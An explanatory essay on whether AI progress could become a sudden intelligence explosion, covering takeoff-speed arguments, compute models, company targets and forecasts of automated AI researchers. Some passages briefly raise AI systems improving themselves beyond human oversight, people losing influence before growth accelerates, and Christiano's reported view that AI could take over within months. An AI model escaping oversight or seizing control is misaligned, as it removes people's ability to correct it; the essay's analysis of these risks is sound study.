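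To estimate *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, it would be better to ask managers how much output would grow with ten times as many researchers than with twice as many. If labour and computing matter equally at the start, doubling the researchers alone would multiply output by 1.33 if *σ* is 0.5 and by 1.46 if it is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell those apart. With ten times as many researchers, output would be multiplied by 1.8 if *σ* is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2.

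## Why do some expect gradual progress and others a sudden burst?

People who expect a sudden burst usually rely on four premises: AI will soon do all AI research, each improvement will then speed up the next, no shortage will stop the process, and faster AI research will quickly change the rest of the world. Most sceptics accept only some of these premises. Part of the dispute is about words, because "gradual" can mean smooth or slow, and smooth growth can still be over in a year or two.

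### Good's argument

Good's 1965 argument starts with an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Ord points out that Good implicitly assumes the step can repeat, with each machine designing its successor.

Good's argument depends heavily on its starting point, a machine far better than everyone at everything, which has already overcome every obstacle to full automation. Good also gave no reason to think each step would be quick. The main reply is that each machine may be harder to improve than the last. That would not undermine his first step, but the later ones could take longer and longer.

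### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours. He argued that a few deep insights could be enough, because something similar had happened in evolution. Human brains are just three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built civilisations.

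He also argued that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or improve extremely quickly, because steady growth at a pace people could follow would require the difficulty of new improvements to rise at almost exactly the right rate.

This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because growth that is technically explosive can look like ordinary progress for years. In the feedback model described earlier, growth is perfectly steady only if *λ* equals *β*, but nearly steady if the two are close. For example, if *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.05 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the first ten doublings take more than three years, and progress is then only 1.4 times faster than at the start.

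Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which spread between firms through trade, copying and staff changing jobs. One team would therefore struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He also expected an AI's power to depend more on accumulated knowledge than on a clever design.

Hanson also thought growth could speed up sharply. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

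The evidence so far is mixed. The leading models need enormous numbers of chips, and several companies have taken turns in the lead, as Hanson's view would suggest. But one general design, the Transformer, works for mathematics, coding and conversation, though only after training on a vast amount of human knowledge.

Faster progress could also make Hanson's reply less reassuring. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a leader four months ahead of its rival is 1.9 times as efficient. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a leader with the same four-month lead is about 470 times as efficient. A small lead in time could therefore become a huge lead in capability, even if the leader has no secret insight. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason self-improvement could let the winner take everything.

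### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that because many people are trying to make AI useful, someone will probably build a slightly worse AI with a slightly smaller effect before anyone builds one that transforms the economy. He answered the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it could suddenly produce a species that was good at it. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems economically valuable.

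Christiano also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 4% | 8% | 14% | 22% | 35% | 60% | 100% |
| Fast takeoff | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 100% |

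In the first row, output doubles between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, before the one-year doubling in year 7. In the second row, output grows by at most 45% over any four-year period before year 7.

The "slow" takeoff has the larger effect throughout the seven years. By the end, the slow-takeoff economy is 6.7 times its original size and the other is 3.1 times. Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world earlier, with more warning before the most dramatic part. He thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

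The main reply is that economic output may be the wrong measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that people could lose the ability to influence the outcome before growth accelerates. Yudkowsky added that regulation and slow adoption might keep AI out of most of the economy until very late. If a company automated its research in secret, the test could show nothing unusual until the burst was under way.

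### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson estimated the length of a takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured it from the point when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could do all of them. His key premise is that AI moves from the first point to the second through increases in effective training compute, which come from more chips and better algorithms.

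The time needed is then roughly the distance divided by the speed. Davidson's best guess was that the last step requires about 10,000 times as much effective computing as the first. At the recent growth rates mentioned earlier, effective computing rises about 13.5-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap takes about three and a half years to cross, even if AI doesn't speed up its own development. In Davidson's model, growing investment and automated research also change the speed, and his central estimate was about three years.

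The weakest part of these forecasts is the distance left to AI that can do 100% of tasks, which nobody has a good way to measure. If the gap is 100-fold, closing it at the recent rate would take under two years, and if it is a million-fold, more than five. Some researchers think today's training methods would never reach 100% of tasks, however much computing companies used.

### Jumps in past technologies

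A 2020 study by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, looked at how often other technologies had progressed abruptly. It covered 37 trends, such as the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers found many of their cases by following up suggestions of abrupt progress.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If the record bridge span had been growing by 2 metres a year and a new bridge beat the expected record by 100 metres, the jump would be worth 50 years. They called a jump large if it was worth more than 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt.

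Ten events passed both tests, including the first nuclear weapons, the George Washington Bridge in New York, a high-temperature superconductor and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. In 48 more cases, something departed from the estimated trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear to draw firm conclusions.

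Large jumps do happen, but we can't infer from the study how often a typical technology makes one, because trends were often included on suspicion of a jump. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but didn't clearly improve explosive power per dollar. Gradual progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aircraft range improved over many years, but the time to cross the Atlantic fell only once an aircraft could fly the whole way.

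The study is even less informative about an intelligence explosion. Its smallest category of jump is ten years of progress at once, or 150 points on an index that rises 15 points a year. The Mythos Preview jump, worth about five months, falls far short. Even a release that delivered three years of progress at once would be too small to count, though it might matter enormously. None of the technologies the study covers did the research on its own successor. The base rate of such jumps is some evidence against one gigantic leap, but it is little guide to whether many small improvements could arrive faster and faster.

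### Smooth or slow

Whether progress is smooth and how long it takes are separate questions.

| | Over decades | Within months or a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | The spread of electricity through factories | Davidson's central estimate; the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues |
| With a sudden jump | One big advance, then the old pace | Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario |

The top-right cell causes most of the confusion. In the 17-month calculation, each doubling of efficiency takes somewhat less time than the last, but no single improvement is surprising given the one before. Someone who plots the results every week will therefore see a smooth curve, while someone who checks once a year will see a burst.

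Ord argues that a model of explosive growth may fit reality for only a short time before something stops it, but capability could still increase enormously in that time. So even if growth must eventually level off, it may not do so soon enough for people to keep up.

### The case for taking compression seriously

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could happen through a "coherent pathway" that is consistent with the existing evidence. They accept that current productivity gains are still too small to trigger one.

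They support the idea with a thought experiment. If there were only a tenth as many human researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a much larger or faster workforce might speed it up dramatically. But losing researchers can change output far more than adding them does. If labour and computing are hard to substitute for each other (the *σ* = 0.5 case from the earlier table), a tenth of the labour would cut research output to 18% of its old level, while ten times the labour would raise it only 1.8-fold.

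Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. METR's later estimate for Anthropic supports the direction of this claim but covers only one company.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a similar but slightly different prediction in *An Alien Mind*. He says internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Over the next few years, he expects capability jumps at least as large as those already seen. Taken literally, this requires the recent pace, which was already very fast, to continue.

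Pachocki also sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, and says algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing. If he is right, a workforce of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips may achieve less than the simplest explosion models predict. He also expects progress to be limited because companies will increasingly have to wait until they are confident they can monitor their models.

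These three accounts are not independent. Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic are both among Chan's co-authors. Company leaders have seen internal results that outsiders haven't, but they also benefit if people think their products are extraordinarily powerful.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay could grow over time.

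The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the rule's 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add only 84 days. That would make the whole sequence about 23% longer if each generation took two months, and twice as long if each took two weeks. The rule would therefore slow a burst proportionally more than ordinary progress, but 84 days would still give people very little time to respond, and the rule doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors.

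### Will AI soon do all of the research?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubt that today's language models can reach human-level intelligence. Marcus has argued for years that they reason unreliably and need explicit symbolic methods alongside neural networks. LeCun thinks they lack an adequate model of how the world works and can't plan well. He also expects human-level AI to come gradually, not in a single event.

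One of LeCun's arguments is that errors accumulate, as in the ten-step project described earlier. If each token has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, a 1,000-token answer would succeed only 37% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes has become much less plausible. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, and a proof checker or test can catch others. Long proofs in Lean are strong evidence that models can produce very long correct answers when they have such feedback. The objection is more persuasive for choosing research directions, where nothing quickly reveals a mistake. Even if language models alone never fully automate research, they might help people find a method that does.

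Naam's criticism of METR's chart, discussed earlier, also bears on this premise. If agents are improving only slowly at real research, full automation is further away than the chart suggests.

### Will improvements keep speeding up, and will anything stop them?

Fewer of the well-known sceptics dispute the returns to research effort (*r*), perhaps because the measure is obscure. Yet someone could accept that full automation is near and still expect no explosion, because historical estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

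In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on external limits. They argue that AI has to learn much of what matters from real-world experience, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to gather. A self-driving car company, for example, can't learn everything about rare accidents in a simulator. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would quickly spread to every skill, but a weaker reason to doubt faster progress in AI research itself, because so much of that work is done on computers.

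### How quickly would the wider world change?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, even if its methods improve quickly. Their central argument is that people and organisations change how they work much more slowly than researchers invent AI methods or developers turn them into useful products. Factories, for example, took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines, not just replace a steam engine.

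Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Chan's group less than the titles of their papers suggest. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, and that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

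Slow adoption would also delay AI's benefits more than some of its harms. A hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before patients benefit, but a hacker can attack the hospital without anyone's permission. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus and a vaccine. AI might speed up the design of both, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

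## When are automated researchers expected?

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, while the AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers altogether in 2027. Experts surveyed about a broader milestone, AI that can do nearly every job, give dates around 2050. If the trend in time horizons continues, AI will be able to do three-month tasks between mid-2027 and mid-2030.

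These dates are of three kinds. A company's target is a goal it may miss or abandon. An extrapolation shows where a measured trend would lead, but not how likely the trend is to continue. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event happens by a certain date, so people can check it later. If a forecaster gives 60% to a hundred different events, about sixty of them should happen.

### OpenAI's targets

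Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced both of the company's targets in an October 2025 livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to The Information, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went further, saying the company expected to meet both dates.

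On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first target, "according to our measurements". Its definition of a research intern is easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. A system that completed one in ten tasks that take a person a few days would arguably qualify. The announcement detailed success rates only for tasks of four to eight hours, and more than half of the successes at that length needed human intervention.

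In its next update, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. So a month after OpenAI said it had an intern, its agents still failed at most four-to-eight-hour tasks unless somebody stepped in. A supervisor can usually tell when a human intern is stuck, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

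Judging whether OpenAI meets the 2028 target will be just as hard. The company wants a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend), but it hasn't said how many projects the system must complete or how good they must be. A fairer test would use research questions chosen in advance and judges from outside the company. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, so it might miss the date by choice.

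### Extending the trend

Suppose an automated researcher must be able to do tasks that take a person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. We can estimate when this will happen from METR's time horizon:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(500 ÷ current horizon)

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, so reaching 500 hours would take at most five doublings. Its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, which would take about 7.3 doublings to reach 500.

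| Doubling time | 500 hours at 50% success | 500 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | End of 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 |

Chan and colleagues say some "tentative extrapolations" have AI automating months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, near the middle of this range.

The starting values are uncertain because METR had few long tasks. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 8 or 32 hours, the dates in the middle column would move by one doubling time, which is three to seven months.

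The type of task matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only a half to a third as long as METR's on a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks. At those ratios, Mythos Preview's horizon would have been about 320 hours on easily checked software, and horizons would pass 500 hours within three months at the four-month rate. Its horizon on internal tasks would have been 5 to 8 hours, which would put the 500-hour date four to six months later than METR's horizon implies.

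OpenAI's figures for unaided agents give a lower starting point. If we treat its two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon on real research tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, which would put three-month tasks at around the start of 2030. This estimate is very rough, since it uses only four success rates and researchers may have changed which jobs they gave to agents. It partly supports Naam's argument that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can do. It gives less support to his claim that the gap is growing quickly, because a five-month doubling time is not much slower than METR's trend.

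The assumption of a constant doubling time is also doubtful. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, five doublings would take 16 months instead of 20. If each took 10% longer, they would take 24 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings should speed up, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They add that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate all coding, or whether any finite horizon would be.

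An earlier forecast shows how much depends on that judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, predicted when AI companies would have an "automated coder", AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Reaching one year takes 1.6 fewer doublings of the time horizon, which is more than six months less at his estimated rate.

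Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes, it would not reach a working year of 2,000 hours until late 2029. He therefore seems to expect the trend to speed up.

Even a model with a 500-hour horizon might not be an automated researcher, because METR's tasks don't require it to choose the problem.

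### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts cover two milestones beyond the automated coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The other milestone is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The blogger thezvi gives his own forecast for the superhuman researcher in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

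In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a forecast for an AI that could build its own successor without human involvement. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast.

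| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
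| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its successor | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot study | 2025 | AI progress three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If before 2100, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
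| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions. The clearest case is the AI Impacts survey, where the two dates are 69 years apart. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the researchers' answers must have depended heavily on the wording. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, partly because the later one requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

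The Forecasting Research Institute's definition sets a much higher bar than automating research, since an AI could run whole machine-learning projects and still be worse at law or therapy than a good lawyer or therapist. The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AI meeting that definition exists before 2100. Combined with the median date of 2050, that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

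OpenAI's 2028 target and the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast differ by more than a year of progress, because the forecast has the more powerful system arriving first. The forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, while OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target with a far weaker system.

Definitions also differ in whether they require AI to do the work or only to be able to do it. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. If a definition ignores cost, a system more expensive than human researchers could meet it much earlier.

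OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that resembles the definition of an automated coder. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. A team willing to give up 90% of its people would have a tenfold uplift, but it would not be fully automated because it would still need the other 10%.

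But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and it requires the AI to beat top experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for a similar and arguably less demanding event.

### The November updates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had the group's earliest forecast, a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the group's new forecast thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

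They calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

A result that surprising can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong, so how far we should update depends mostly on how much we trust the measurement. Suppose we had given the speed-up a 4% chance, and METR would report such a result 60% of the time if the speed-up were real. If METR would also report it 10% of the time when the speed-up wasn't real, the probability should rise only to 20%. If the rate of false reports were 1%, the probability should rise to 71%.

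There are reasons to be cautious about this estimate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on its assumptions about how difficult the tests were. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.5. The estimate also covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, only modestly faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year.

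Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the evidence into dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

- Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.
- A simpler extrapolation of research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
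- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

The four methods give similar dates, but this agreement is weak evidence because at least two of them depend on data from Anthropic alone. The last two also assume that automation doesn't speed up the trend any further. If it does, their dates would be too late. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

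Other forecasters reacted less strongly. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

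These forecasts all respond to the same report, so they don't independently confirm one another. Google's leaders have made similar but vaguer comments. According to the blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on 28 October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. He gave no verifiable figures.

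### The forecasting record

The AI Futures Project became well known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and triggers an intelligence explosion in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the explosion, but his median estimate had already moved from 2027 to 2028. These estimates are consistent because if he gave 2027 a 25% chance and each later year less, most of the probability could still lie after 2027.

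The group's dates then moved much later, and then earlier again. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dates that move by years within a few months can't be very precise, even though it is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

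Results for the scenario are mixed. In an early grading, its authors estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events two years away in the scenario would take just over three years. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress on uplift, which matters most to an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. AI companies' revenue was at 80%, but has since passed the scenario's prediction.

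By November, the authors thought AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, the scenario's weakest prediction became too cautious within months, though the 17% may have been a better guide if the estimate is much too high.

Other forecasters have also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its current panel's median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

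A Redwood Research author underestimated AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks, expecting it to be about 4 times METR's instead of 20 times. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasts for 2025 tended to be too high, but argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of it. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had generally made bolder predictions about benchmarks. But a good benchmark forecaster may not be good at predicting when AI will automate research. Someone can correctly expect scores to rise quickly and still expect automation to come late, because they think benchmarks leave out much of the job.

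People have also overestimated how useful AI would be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' tasks took longer with AI. Beforehand, the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

Companies' predictions have sometimes come true late. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was more than 80%, or at least 90% on the company's broader count. Amodei was right that a big change was coming, but he expected it too soon, even for a company with strong reasons to adopt AI quickly.

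Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI, in the sense of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but says a more precise one with earlier milestones would have been better. The essay restates the prediction in terms that people can check and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. In November, METR found that AI by itself still couldn't make the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models, so the prediction would require an enormous improvement within a few months.

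The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 may be harder to score. It assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, but further pauses like OpenAI's, or a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, might count as such a slowdown. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or the companies had slowed down enough that it no longer applied.
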